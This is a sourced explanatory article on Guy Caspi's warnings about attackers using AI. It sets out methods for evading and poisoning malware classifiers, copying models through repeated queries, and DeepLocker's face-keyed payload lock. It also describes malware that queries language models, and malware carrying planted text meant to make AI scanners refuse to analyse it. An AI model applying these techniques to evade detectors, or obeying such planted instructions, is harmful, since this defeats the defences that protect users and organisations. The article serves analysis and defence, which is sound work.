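# Guy Caspi's warnings about attackers using AI and machine learning in cyberattacks

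## Who Guy Caspi is and what he warned about

Guy Caspi is an Israeli technology executive who co-founded the computer security company Deep Instinct in 2015 and was its chief executive until September 2022. In articles, talks and interviews, he argued that malware (software that harms, spies on or takes control of a computer) was changing too fast for existing defences to keep up. From 2019 he also warned that attackers would use artificial intelligence themselves. He recommended deep learning as a defence. Deep learning is a branch of machine learning, which fits a program's behaviour to examples instead of relying on hand-written rules, and it uses many-layered neural networks that can learn from raw data.

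Caspi began his career in an elite cyber unit of the Israeli military. Around the start of 2022 he said, in Tanium's *How Deep Learning Is Rewriting the Rules of Cybersecurity*, that he had worked in the field for almost 28 years, since the age of 18. Seeing the attacker's side had taught him that getting into an organisation is "not that difficult", and he gave this as one of his main reasons for starting Deep Instinct. He said in CIO Influence's *ITechnology Interview with Guy Caspi, Co-Founder and CEO at Deep Instinct* that, after the military and before founding Deep Instinct, he spent about a decade in executive posts at Comverse, a telecommunications software group that later became Verint and Mavenir. The World Economic Forum's short biography, *Guy Caspi*, lists him as president and general manager of a Comverse division. He founded Deep Instinct with Nadav Maman and Eli David, a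 university lecturer in machine learning who became its chief technology officer.

Lane Bess, a former head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, replaced Caspi as Deep Instinct's chief executive on 20 September 2022. Deep Instinct (2022) announced that Caspi would chair the board and become chief product officer. The company's later *Leadership Team* page lists him as chairman, chief alliance officer and general manager of the Tel Aviv office. New funding that came with the change would bring the total raised to about $305 million, according to Calcalist's *Deep Instinct raises $62 million from BlackRock and Chrysalis*.

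Caspi had a direct commercial interest in the threats he described, because his company, Deep Instinct, sold deep learning as the answer to them. Deep Instinct also sponsored the London conference where he spoke in March 2022, and Tanium, the security firm that published the long interview with him, had become a business partner in November 2021. When he dismissed another specialist's doubts about deep learning, Vanian (2022), in *Using A.I to repel hackers is complicated. But these tricks can help*, remarked that the disagreement "makes sense" given what the company sells. "My religion is deep learning," Caspi said in the same conversation. His forecasts could still be right, but his commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who were not selling the remedy.

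### How a scanner recognises malware

The oldest kind of antivirus scanner uses signatures, which are patterns or fingerprints that identify known malware. Analysts store a signature for each piece of malware they study, and the scanner on each customer's computer blocks incoming files that match one. This method is quick and rarely flags a harmless file, but it catches only malware that somebody has already catalogued. In *Introducing Deep Learning*, Caspi (2016) complained that companies sometimes released a signature months after first detecting the malware. By then, its maker may well have released a variant that does the same harm but no longer matches the signature.

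Security companies tried to close the gap by watching what programs do. A behavioural monitor looks for suspicious actions on the live machine, so some harm may occur before it raises an alarm. A sandbox first runs the file in an isolated, simulated computer. Caspi granted that sandboxes were quite accurate, but they took time, and some newer malware stayed inactive until the test was over.

A malware classifier is a trained model that labels a file harmful or harmless. Its makers collect many files they already know to be harmful or harmless and feed them to a program that guesses a label for each. The program repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors until it labels most of the examples correctly. The trained model can then calculate a score for any file, including one nobody has seen before, and the scanner blocks the file if the score passes a set threshold. It can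 therefore catch a changed copy of known malware if the copy still resembles the original in the features the model has learned to weigh. The classifier still misses some malware and flags some harmless files, and a stricter threshold reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

In older classifiers, engineers chose which features of a file the model would consider. Deep learning works from the raw file instead. Deep Instinct trained its network on tens of millions of malicious and legitimate files, broken into very small pieces, according to *Deep Instinct*, a 2016 account from Tom's Hardware. The company then sent the trained network to customers' devices, where it stayed fixed until the next update.

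People still have to label the data. Caspi told Tanium that he had "zero people who are analyzing malware", because the system learned on its own. A few months later he told Vanian that more than 25 full-time employees spent most of their time annotating data. The two statements are compatible only if labelling a file does not count as analysing it, and the later one gives a better idea of how much work it takes to build a classifier.

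Tom's Hardware reported a test on 16,000 malware samples in which Deep Instinct's network recognised 98.86% and a group of established products averaged 61%. It added that the network had trained on about 8,000 of those samples. A classifier's success on files it trained on is weak evidence of how well it will detect new malware, which Caspi promised to stop.

### From changing malware to attackers with AI

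Caspi's earliest articles do not mention attackers using AI. In *Deep Learning*, published in a trade magazine's April issue, Caspi (2016) wrote that nearly all new malware was "based on small mutations of known malware", and that by some estimates the vast majority differed from older malware by less than two percent. He did not identify the estimates. His co-founder David made the same claim in almost the same words to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, also without a source. By September, Caspi was stating without hedging that small mutations made up "more than 99%" of new threats.

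His daily totals also varied, from hundreds of thousands of new pieces of malware in April 2016 to a million new variants that September and half a million in 2022. The lowest figure has some outside support. Duen Horng Chau of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Communications of the ACM that a security company had to handle more than hundreds of thousands of files a day, but Chau's count included harmless files.

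*Preventing Cyber-Attacks*, an April 2017 interview in Leaders Magazine, covers the same subject. Caspi said, "The degree of sophistication of the malware continues to increase," and argued that companies needed to block attacks, not merely raise alerts about them. AI appears in the interview only as a tool for defenders.

That changed in 2019, first for the company and then for its chief executive. Deep Instinct's blog post *How AI can be used for Malicious Purposes* (19 May 2019) divides AI attacks into three kinds according to where the AI is located.

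Machine learning may be built into the malware itself. The post describes hypothetical malware that learns what normal activity on a machine looks like and becomes stealthier when something seems unusual. It also cites DeepLocker, an IBM demonstration that used face recognition to pick its victim. The most developed example concerns virtual machines, the simulated computers on which researchers run suspect files. Much sophisticated malware checks for a virtual machine and stays inactive if it finds one. But cloud servers are also virtual machines, so this precaution makes the malware skip real targets too. A malware writer could train a small classifier on details such as system settings and loaded drivers to tell a researcher's machine from an ordinary cloud server, which would let the malware spread further.

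The AI may instead stay on the attacker's own computers. A thief who has copied files from victims could use a language-processing program to pick out card numbers, passwords and confidential documents. Image recognition could search millions of stolen photographs for famous faces, a reference to the leak of celebrities' private pictures from Apple's iCloud. Text-generating models could write spear-phishing messages, which use facts about a particular person to deceive them. Writing such messages had previously taken skilled labour. These attacks are harder to investigate because the malware recovered from the victim's machine contains no AI.

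An attacker may also use AI against the defender's AI. The post's main example is the evasion attack, in which an attacker uses the mathematics of training to craft an input that a trained model misclassifies. It also describes attackers feeding malicious data into a network monitor until it starts blocking legitimate traffic and causes an outage.

Deep Instinct acknowledged in the post that attackers' AI was "mainly being used in academia and not in practical attacks", which it attributed to high costs, missing skills and a lack of tools. It expected the techniques to move from proof-of-concept demonstrations by researchers to full-scale attacks as computing power and algorithms became easier to get, but it didn't say when.

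Caspi should not get the credit for this scheme. The post is unsigned, and the company blog's list of articles by Caspi does not include it. Nearly the same text had appeared five weeks earlier, on 15 April, under the name of Stuart Fisher, a senior vice president at the company. *What happens when AI falls into the wrong hands* (Fisher, 2019) has the same three kinds, examples and admission. A third text, Help Net Security's *AI vs. AI* (August 2019), also starts from DeepLocker and ends by recommending deep learning, but the archived article has no byline and nothing else connects it to Caspi.

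The earliest known text by Caspi that predicts attackers' use of AI is *Beating the Bullet*, which Deep Instinct published on its blog on 15 September 2019 and lists among his articles. "The days of AI in the attack domain are undoubtedly approaching," he wrote. He spent most of the article arguing for stopping malware before it runs. In one paragraph near the end, he wrote that machine learning products had given reasonable protection against malware written by people, but that "AI-based malware is altogether another ball game" because its makers could design it to evade them. He mentioned recent events in which AI products had proved vulnerable but named none, and he gave no example of AI-based malware. A shorter version under his byline, SC Magazine's *How deep learning technology acts pre-emptively to stop attackers*, keeps the opening forecast but omits the paragraph on AI-based malware.

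### From forecast to present tense

In July 2020, at an online conference held by the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, Caspi described a "significant war" between the superpowers in which at least 15 countries were taking part. Vidal (2020), in *2020 will be a successful year for hackers warns Deep Instinct CEO*, quotes him saying that its effects "trickle down to criminal organizations, anarchists, and hackers", and that this showed in the frequency and quality of ordinary attacks. He also expected the pandemic to help attackers, since working from home gave them more ways in. He did not mention attackers using AI.

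By the start of 2022, Caspi had told Tanium that attackers were already using hostile AI against defensive products, working out a product's logic in order "to subvert the functionality of a benign AI algorithm". The wording comes almost unchanged from the company's 2019 account of attacks on defensive AI. In 2019, however, the company placed such attacks mainly in academia. Caspi now said criminals were carrying them out, although he named no incident, victim or piece of malware. When Tanium asked later in the interview for the biggest emerging threats of the coming year, he listed attacks that live in a computer's memory, attacks that begin with office documents, and coordinated attacks on several parts of an organisation at once, but did not include AI.

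The London talk followed in March 2022, a month into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Calcalist's *Guy Caspi* (2022) reports his warning that AI was being used "not only by the good guys, but also by the bad", who used it "to attack in unique and dangerous ways". He did not describe any of those ways. He spoke specifically about wipers (programs that destroy the data on a system), which he compared to ballistic missiles, and about volunteer hackers joining the war on Ukraine's side. He also argued that human analysts could no longer respond fast enough.

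Caspi made his strongest statement that summer in the interview with CIO Influence, where he said that machine learning and "adversarial AI attacks" were now "in the hands of common cyber criminals". A remark about that week's Black Hat security conference dates the interview to August 2022. If he was right, attackers no longer needed a state's resources or a researcher's training to use a technique his company had called mainly academic three years earlier. He again gave no example of such an attack, and he then presented Deep Instinct's product as immune to them.

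Caspi's last known dated statement is a quotation about the company's product in the announcement of 20 September 2022. That was about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave the general public access to a large language model, a system that writes prose and computer code on request. No warning from him dated 2023 to 2026 is known. An undated company page, Deep Instinct's *Preemptive Data Security, Powered by Deep Learning*, still quotes him on the need for prevention, but the wording closely matches the August 2022 interview. Bess, the new chief executive, has since taken over warning the public. In June 2025, Deep Instinct (2025) quoted Bess calling the industry's habit of detecting attacks and then responding "no match for AI-powered threats".

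## Malware that changes to escape detection

With his two-percent estimate of April 2016, Caspi warned about small changes to known malware. He compared the problem to a photograph of a dog, which people still recognise after someone alters a small percentage of the pixels. Many security products failed to recognise malware after an equally small change, but he believed that deep learning could recognise it.

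### The two-percent claim

Caspi did not explain what the two percent measured, which makes the figure hard to check. If a malware writer inserts a single byte near the start of a file, every later byte shifts by one place, so a position-by-position comparison would find most of the file changed. Malware writers also compress or encrypt their programs and add a short routine that unpacks them at run time. The stored file then shares almost no bytes with the original but does the same harm. Caspi's figure is plausible only on some looser measure, such as shared code after unpacking.

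Caspi's more basic point is that tiny changes to a file defeat exact matching. An exact fingerprint is a number calculated from every byte of a file. For example, a simple fingerprint might multiply each byte's value by its position and add the results. A file of four bytes with the values 12, 7, 30 and 5 would then have the fingerprint 12 + 14 + 90 + 20 = 136. If the malware's writer changes the 7 to an 8, the total becomes 138, and a scanner looking for 136 finds no match. Real fingerprints use more complex arithmetic, in which changing one byte alters about half the bits of the result, so the scanner can't look for similar fingerprints either. Some signatures instead describe a characteristic stretch of code. They still work after changes elsewhere in the file but fail once the writer alters that stretch.

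Attackers automated changes to malware long before they had language models. A typical tool encrypts each copy with a new key, or swaps instructions for others with the same effect. Scholes (2026), in *AI malware*, quotes Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, as saying that criminals can already buy such tools and that they work very well. Hutchins says security companies moved from signatures to watching what programs do because of these tools. Attackers therefore did not need AI to produce the many variants that Caspi described in 2016.

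A classifier can recognise a near copy of known malware, but it goes out of date. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran two versions of EMBER, a standard research classifier, on about 44,600 unaltered malware files. The version trained on 2018 data recognised 42.1% of them, and the one trained on files from 2023 and 2024 recognised 97.6%. The older version would probably have done better if nearly all new malware were a slight variation on old malware. The comparison is only suggestive, because the newer version also examines more features of each file, and both use decision trees instead of deep learning.

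### Blind and guided variation

In an evasion attack, the attacker uses a classifier's outputs or internal values to choose how to change the malware. A tool that makes variants without this information is changing the malware blindly.

For example, a classifier might add 3 points for each function that malware often uses, subtract 2 for each piece of ordinary text, and block any file that scores 5 or more. Malware with four such functions and one piece of text scores 12 − 2 = 10. The attacker can't remove the functions, because the malware needs them, and adding random bytes doesn't change the score. But adding three more pieces of ordinary text lowers it to 12 − 8 = 4, so the file gets through with its behaviour unchanged.

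Attackers rarely know a real classifier's scoring so exactly. If they have the model's internal numbers (a "white-box" attack), they can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change in each part of the input would affect the score. If they see only the verdicts (a "black-box" attack), they can alter a file, submit it, keep the changes that help and try again. Some research tools automate this with reinforcement learning, trial-and-error training that rewards a program each time it gets a file past the classifier.

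*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports that altering malware without using information about the detector rarely got it past MalConv, a published deep learning classifier that, like Deep Instinct's, works from a program's raw bytes. In a test of 1,000 malware files that MalConv detected, appending up to 100 kilobytes of random bytes let none escape detection, and appending bytes from harmless programs let at most 1% escape. The paper names one exception, a white-box attack by Kolosnjaji and colleagues that uses the model's gradient to choose the added bytes.

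These results support Caspi's argument for arbitrary changes. The dog in his photograph stays recognisable after such changes, and a deep network can likewise ignore meaningless additions to a file. But the comparison leaves out changes designed to mislead the network. By 2014, researchers had shown that alterations too slight for a person to notice could make an image network mislabel a picture.

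### Attacks on malware classifiers

Gym-malware, an early tool that introduced reinforcement learning to malware evasion, got between 10% and 24% of its test files past a classifier, about two percentage points more than random choices did. A later tool, MAB-Malware, which can target MalConv among others, reached 74% to 97% against openly available classifiers.

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports similar rates for MalConv, which missed between 90% and 93% of the malware files altered by the two most successful tools, MAB-Malware and one that edited part of the header at the start of the file. The same experiments also altered harmless programs so that a classifier would flag them, an attack that can do damage by making a scanner block legitimate software. The best tools succeeded with 84% to 97% of those files.

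The header result is hard to reconcile with *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, where an attack on the same part of the file got only 0.1% of malware past MalConv. Each research group can train the MalConv design on its own files, and differences in the training data and the blocking threshold probably explain much of the gap. Neither figure represents deep learning in general.

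Attackers can also disguise a program's behaviour, although Hutchins is right that rewriting its code does not by itself hide what it does. *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to mislead deep learning models that judge a program by the sequence of actions it performs. The altered malware kept working and evaded several such models.

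In the largest of the recent experiments, Košťál and Jureček ran five evasion tools on tens of thousands of malware files and kept the most successful altered version of each. Of the files that the 2018 version of EMBER had originally detected, 98.35% escaped detection after being altered in one collection and 92.20% in another. They did not check that the altered programs still ran, so some of these successes may be broken files. The 2018 version was also an easy target. The tools had little success against the 2024 version, and most of the ten leading antivirus products in the study resisted the altered files.

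An attacker's success depends heavily on whether they can practise on the model they need to fool. The research tool AMG learned to get 53.84% of files past EMBER, but only 11.41% of those also got past MalConv, and an average of 2.31% got past commercial products. Random changes did better against the commercial products, at 11.65%. By contrast, a newer tool, MalwareTotal, reportedly evaded two highly rated commercial products at rates of 92.63% and 98.52%.

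### Could attackers study Caspi's network?

Caspi told Tanium that his company's biggest advantage against hostile AI was its use of deep learning, because "You cannot reverse-engineer deep learning." He had a point if he meant that nobody can turn a large network back into a short list of readable rules, but an evasion attack doesn't need one. A black-box tool needs only the detector's verdict on each file, and a white-box tool uses the network's parameters without anyone understanding what they represent.

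An outsider may also be able to copy a model's behaviour by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes frequent attempts to copy Gemini, Google's large language model, this way. One attempt involved more than 100,000 prompts, and Google says it recognised the attack in real time and limited the risk. A malware classifier reveals less with each answer because it returns only a score or a verdict, but an attacker who owns the software can query it as often as they like.

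Deep Instinct's design may have made that easier, because each customer's computers held the complete trained network and, as Caspi told Tanium, it needed no connection to the cloud. This gave customers fast decisions and protected machines that were offline, but it would also let an attacker with a licensed or stolen copy test variants privately, and the company might never see the failed attempts. With more effort, the attacker might extract the network's weights and mount a white-box attack, though encryption and frequent updates would make this harder. Researchers already do something similar to other products with MAB-Malware, which can attack a commercial antivirus program running in a virtual machine. A vendor that keeps its classifier on its own servers can at least limit the number of queries and look for a run of nearly identical files.

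In August 2022 Caspi went further and told CIO Influence that Deep Instinct's product "has proven to be immune to these types of adversarial attacks" because of its purpose-built networks, but he cited no test. Earlier in the interview he had claimed only that extra layers of behavioural analysis in the product for customers' computers would "better protect against ML evasion and poisoning techniques". An immune network would not need these layers for that purpose. Košťál and Jureček withheld the names of the antivirus companies, so their results can't show how Deep Instinct's product performed. The experiments on other classifiers, including MalConv, give good reason to doubt immunity, though they don't show how hard Caspi's network was to fool.

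### The dispute with Zulfikar Ramzan

Caspi's best-known critic on this subject was Zulfikar Ramzan, a former chief technology officer of the security company RSA. Vanian (2022) reported his objections in *‘Deep learning is a completely terrible idea for security,’ says cybersecurity expert* in February 2022 and put them to Caspi a few months later. Ramzan allowed for exceptions and did not object to simpler machine learning, which many security products already used. He thought rule-based systems were easier to describe and debug.

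Ramzan argued that security researchers might not have enough clean data, whereas deep learning had succeeded with images because researchers had many labelled pictures to train on. Caspi agreed that most companies lacked suitable data, but said they could overcome this by paying people to label it, as Deep Instinct did. That is reasonable for a specialist company that can afford it, but less helpful to anyone who relies on public collections. For example, the type labels in one of Košťál and Jureček's collections came from software that combines results from many antivirus products, so the labels may include those products' mistakes.

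One objection was that criminals could use data poisoning, which corrupts the training examples, to subtly influence a network without the company noticing. Caspi told Vanian that this would be "mission impossible" because most companies train their networks offline in their own data centres. He conceded that an insider could still tamper with the model, but said companies could deal with that by limiting access to trusted employees.

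Training offline keeps intruders away from the training computer, but malware samples still have to come from outside, and attackers write them. An attacker could release files designed to mislead a future model and wait for security companies to collect them. Košťál and Jureček added altered malware, falsely labelled "harmless", to a classifier's training set, where it made up 0.5% of the data. After retraining, the share of altered malware that escaped the classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. The attack depended on the false labels as well as the files, so Deep Instinct's human labellers were probably a better defence than its offline data centre.

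Neither measure protects against evasion, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and looks for a file that the finished model gets wrong. That model was on every customer's machine.

Ramzan also worried that nobody could fully explain a deep network's decisions. He recalled an eminent engineer who had built an AI malware detector without realising that the training data included each file's creation time. The model had begun to use these timestamps, which have nothing to do with whether a program is harmful. Ramzan found the error only because he noticed that the data contained irrelevant attributes.

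*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes a more recent case of the same kind, involving Linux programs. A simple model using only ten details from each file's header separated harmful programs from harmless ones almost perfectly. One likely reason is that 61% of the harmless programs could load at any address in memory, compared with 0.85% of the malware. Whoever builds a program chooses whether it has this property, which does not make it safe. When the researchers compared malware only with harmless programs that lacked the property, MalConv detected 51% of the malware at a threshold that would flag one harmless file in a thousand.

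Caspi replied that statistical methods gave a decent, if imperfect, understanding of how a network worked. He also compared deep learning to medicines that doctors trust because of their results, even when nobody can say exactly how they work. Ramzan had the stronger argument on this point, because malware writers deliberately change their programs to get around whatever is blocking them, which makes good results on past malware weaker evidence than a successful drug trial. As Ramzan's timestamp story shows, an attacker who discovers that a model relies on an irrelevant detail can change that detail.

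### Malware rewritten by a language model

A large language model can also produce variants by writing a different program that does the same job, rather than shuffling or encrypting existing code. In early June 2025, Google's researchers found malware, which they named PROMPTFLUX, that was designed to use a model in this way while running on a victim's computer.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published on 5 November, describes PROMPTFLUX as a dropper, a program that delivers other software, with a decoy installer to hide its activity. PROMPTFLUX prompts Gemini for code that will avoid antivirus detection. One version prompts Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour while keeping the decoy, its Gemini access key and the instructions for the next rewrite. Each rewrite would have a new fingerprint.

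PROMPTFLUX was experimental when Google examined it. Its author had disabled the function that would have updated the program, and Google found that it could not compromise a victim's device or network. Google shut down the accounts and other resources connected with it. Google did not publish any tests of the rewritten versions against antivirus products, so its findings don't show whether they would have escaped detection.

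According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), Google discovered PROMPTFLUX among files uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus products. The malware's author kept uploading new versions, probably to see which ones the products would detect. Nothing in Google's description suggests that the malware passed the results to Gemini, so the automatic rewriting still didn't use them, and any guidance came from the author. Testing on a public service also led Google to the malware, a risk that an attacker with a private copy of a scanner would avoid.

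Specialists disagreed about how much the discovery mattered. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout told Assured Intelligence (2025) that Google's findings showed malware using a language model during an attack to change itself and gain new functions. Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, called the discoveries "pretty minor". Gee's view fits the evidence better for PROMPTFLUX, because older tools could already change malware's fingerprint as often as an attacker liked, without contacting a company that could cut off access.

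Google's February 2026 account describes a related program, HONESTCUE, which its researchers first saw in September 2025. HONESTCUE requests its next-stage code from Gemini and runs it directly in memory, so that code is never saved to disk, where a scanner could examine it. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that one person or a small group had made HONESTCUE and was probably still at the proof-of-concept stage. Here too, a single user had submitted many slightly different samples to VirusTotal.

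Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that attackers linked to Russia used two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of harmless code, apparently written by a language model before the attacks to hide the harmful part. LONGSTREAM, for example, checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. In CANFAIL, the model had left comments pointing out which blocks of code did nothing. Google does not report whether the padding got either program past a scanner.

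Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from the research team at Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples linked to AI, some only because they used an AI product's name. Only 12 were found on the company's customers' computers, and its products detected all 12. Unit 42 concluded, "The AI component does not evade detection." Seven of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program partly written with a language model, and its makers had built all seven within six days.

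That conclusion is too broad for the data. Palo Alto Networks sells the products in question, and a study of known samples misses malware that nobody has noticed. The records from customers' computers also end in June 2025, the month Google first identified PROMPTFLUX. Those records do show that producing variants quickly with AI was not enough to get FunkSec past one widely used set of defences.

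Attackers have also begun to target defenders' AI, as Caspi said they were doing in 2022, though the known cases involve language models rather than malware classifiers. Google's November 2025 account lists FRUITSHELL, malware used in real operations that contains written instructions meant to stop AI security tools from detecting or analysing it. A criminal group put text about forbidden subjects into its malware in the third quarter of 2026 so that AI scanners would refuse to inspect the code, according to Calcalist's *Cybercriminals are turning AI’s safety guardrails against it*.

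## DeepLocker and malware that uses an AI model

Caspi gave no example of the "AI-based malware" he predicted in September 2019. Four months earlier, his company had named one example, DeepLocker, which IBM built as a proof of concept in 2018. DeepLocker uses a neural network to keep its payload, the part that does the damage, locked until it reaches a chosen victim.

### How the lock works

Malware aimed at one victim usually contains a rule such as "run only if the computer has this name". An analyst who obtains the file can read the rule and learn who the target is, or remove it and watch the payload run in a sandbox. Encrypting the payload doesn't help the attacker much if the file also contains the key.

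In August 2018, IBM described DeepLocker, an ordinary-looking program, such as a video-calling app, that carries an encrypted payload and a neural network. While the app runs normally, it passes information about its surroundings, such as camera images, to the network. IBM trained the network so that only the target's face leads to the correct decryption key. The program therefore contains neither the key nor a readable rule for identifying the target. In front of anyone else, the payload stays encrypted and the app works normally.

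Two pictures of one person are never identical, so the network has to handle the differences. In a much simplified version, it might turn each picture into four numbers between 0 and 1, which the program rounds to make a key. One picture of the target gives 0.93, 0.11, 0.88 and 0.07, and another, in worse light, gives 0.81, 0.22, 0.74 and 0.15. Both round to 1010, the correct key. A stranger's face gives 0.35, 0.64, 0.91 and 0.12, which rounds to 0110 and unlocks nothing. An analyst could try all 16 four-digit keys instantly, but a key of 128 binary digits has more possible values than any computer could try.

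The analyst can't read the target's identity out of the network either, because it consists of many numbers, none of which identifies the target. IBM argued that the design hides what kind of target the malware is built to find, which particular target it is, and what the payload will do. The kind of target is probably the easiest to work out, since an app that sends camera pictures to a hidden network is presumably meant to recognize something visible. An analyst who suspected that the target was a particular politician could test the network with that politician's photograph. But without a good guess, the analyst would have to try the faces of everyone who might be worth attacking.

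Automatic scanners have little evidence with which to detect DeepLocker. A sandbox shows only the harmless app, because the target isn't present to trigger the attack. Some security products look for malware contacting its operator for instructions, but DeepLocker already contains everything it needs. In eWEEK's *IBM Demonstrates DeepLocker AI Malware at Black Hat*, IBM's Dhilung Kirat pointed out that the neural network need not look suspicious, because many legitimate programs now include one.

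### The demonstration at Black Hat

Kirat, Jiyong Jang and Marc Stoecklin presented IBM Research's *DeepLocker* at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on 9 August 2018. Their payload was WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware that encrypts a victim's files and demands money for their return. They hid it in a video-conferencing app and trained the network to recognise one person's face. According to IBM, antivirus engines and sandboxes did not detect the disguised ransomware, but its announcement does not include product names or detection rates.

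The trigger could be something other than a face. In SecurityWeek's *IBM Researchers Describe “DeepLocker” as a Stealthy, Evasive, Targeted Attack Methodology*, IBM suggested that a network could recognise a journalist by the writing style of the documents on a computer, then confirm the match by location and internet address. An attacker could reach the target by tampering with popular software before users downloaded it, as attackers had done with the cleaning program CCleaner. Millions of people might install the altered copy, but it would harm only the target.

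IBM said it wanted to raise awareness, show that attackers could already build such malware from public tools, and help defenders prepare. Stoecklin told eWEEK that IBM had not seen attackers using anything like it, but IBM called such attacks "only a matter of time" and said it would not be surprised if they had already begun. Like Caspi, IBM sold security products and so had a commercial reason to raise the alarm. Ilia Kolochenko, who ran the security company High-Tech Bridge, told SecurityWeek that existing defences could reliably handle whatever criminals did with machine learning, and that he saw "absolutely no reason for panic today".

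DeepLocker complicates Caspi's argument that companies should stop malware before it runs. A classifier that examines the file in advance, as Deep Instinct's did, can judge the app, the neural network and the encrypted data, but not the payload hidden in that data. IBM recommended monitoring how an app behaves on many users' devices and raising an alarm when it does something unexpected. That method detects the payload only after it has begun to act, when the intended victim is already under attack.

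### Locking a payload without AI

IBM contrasted DeepLocker with earlier targeted malware, whose triggers it said skilled analysts could expose. But at least one earlier program, the spying malware Gauss, had kept its trigger secret without AI. Kaspersky, the Russian security company, had recorded more than 2,500 Gauss infections by August 2012, mostly in the Middle East. Gauss spread an encrypted payload on USB sticks, and only a particular computer, or a few, could unlock it.

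Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* describes the procedure. Gauss lists the folders in which Windows looks for programs, along with certain names from the folder of installed programs. It forms every pair from the list, adds some fixed bytes to each pair and calculates a fingerprint, then takes the fingerprint of that fingerprint, and so on 10,000 times. If the result matches a value stored in the malware, Gauss repeats the calculation with different fixed bytes to get the decryption key, and if no pair matches, it stops.

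An analyst can use the stored value to check a guess but can't calculate the answer from it, and the 10,000 repetitions make every guess slower. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations without success and asked cryptographers for help. It learned that the missing program's name began with a special symbol or a letter from a script such as Arabic or Hebrew. Kaspersky's Schouwenberg warned in Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* that even someone who broke the encryption and read the payload might never learn which configuration the attackers were looking for.

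*On Gauss* (2012) suggests that Gauss's designers had learned from Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet's code was unprotected, and researchers soon worked out which industrial equipment it targeted. SecurityWeek argued in 2018 that DeepLocker's method would almost certainly have kept Stuxnet's payload secret. A lock like Gauss's might also have done so, since Stuxnet targeted a particular arrangement of equipment and software. Kaspersky's *Equation Group Questions and Answers* describes a similar lock in GrayFish, which calculated its key from an identifier belonging to the victim's Windows folder, tying the next stage of the malware to a single machine.

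These older locks need an exact match, because changing one character in a folder name produces a completely different key. They could not use a face or a voice, which comes out slightly different every time a device records it. The neural network can, because it turns varying pictures of one person into the same key. An attacker can therefore follow a person from one computer to another without knowing anything about the machines. But the network can miss its target in bad light or, more rarely, mistake a stranger for the target. It also hides what kind of trigger the malware uses somewhat better than Gauss did, though Gauss had already hidden the particular target and the payload.

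### The Help Net Security account

A year after the demonstration, Help Net Security published its unsigned article on the battle between good and bad AI, which uses DeepLocker as its main example but gets the mechanism wrong. It states that the ransomware "successfully compromised a face recognition algorithm" to choose a computer to attack, which suggests an evasion attack on somebody else's model. IBM had trained its own network, and that network worked as designed.

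The article also describes an "unassuming user" entering a password that unlocks the payload. IBM had used the word "password", in quotation marks, for the key that the program calculates from the network's output. The victim types nothing and only has to sit in front of the camera. The article's next paragraph contradicts this description, stating that a user entering a password does not set off the attack. Deep Instinct's own post of May 2019 correctly described the attack as beginning when the camera picks up the target.

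The article's first conclusion from this account is that such attacks could outpace people in finding targets and carrying out attacks. But people, not DeepLocker, choose the victim, collect pictures, train the network and distribute the app. The finished program can check faces on a million computers at once, which no team of people could do, but Gauss could check folder names just as widely. Ordinary ransomware also strikes sooner, because it doesn't wait for one person to appear. DeepLocker's real advantage over people is making an analyst's work much harder.

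The article also claims that the AI triggers these attacks, not the developer or the user. Nobody gives an order at the moment of the attack, but the network applies a condition that its maker chose. IBM called the victim's face "the preprogrammed key", and SecurityWeek reported that the operator defines the target. The article also imagines malicious AI that keeps learning and selects its own targets, but IBM finished training DeepLocker's network before the demonstration. The maker does lose some control, because the network might mistakenly unlock the payload for a lookalike.

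The claim that culprits become harder to find has more merit, though the article explains it by the "psychological distance" that AI puts between attacker and victim. SecurityWeek gave a better reason. Investigators often learn about an attacker from the payload's code, which they can't do if they can't open the payload. But SecurityWeek overstated the problem in concluding that attribution "becomes almost impossible". Kaspersky could not open Gauss's payload, but it still studied the malware's other modules, its communications and where its victims were. With DeepLocker, investigators could also examine how the attacker had tampered with the carrier app. If the attack succeeded, they could infer from the victim's identity who might have wanted it. And Gauss's creators had already kept a payload from investigators without using AI.

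### Malware that calls a language model

Most of the AI-using malware discovered since 2025, including PROMPTFLUX, sends requests to a large language model while it runs, rather than carrying its own trained neural network as DeepLocker does.

The best-documented case from real attacks is PROMPTSTEAL, also called LAMEHUG. Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team found it in July 2025 in phishing emails to government officials, according to *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack methods. MITRE attributes it to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which identified it in June, called it the first malware it had observed querying a language model in live operations.

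PROMPTSTEAL poses as an image generator. While the victim uses it, the program sends fixed requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available model hosted on the Hugging Face platform. One request is for Windows commands that collect details of the computer and its network, and another is for commands that copy documents from the user's folders. PROMPTSTEAL runs the returned commands without checking them and sends the results to the attackers' server.

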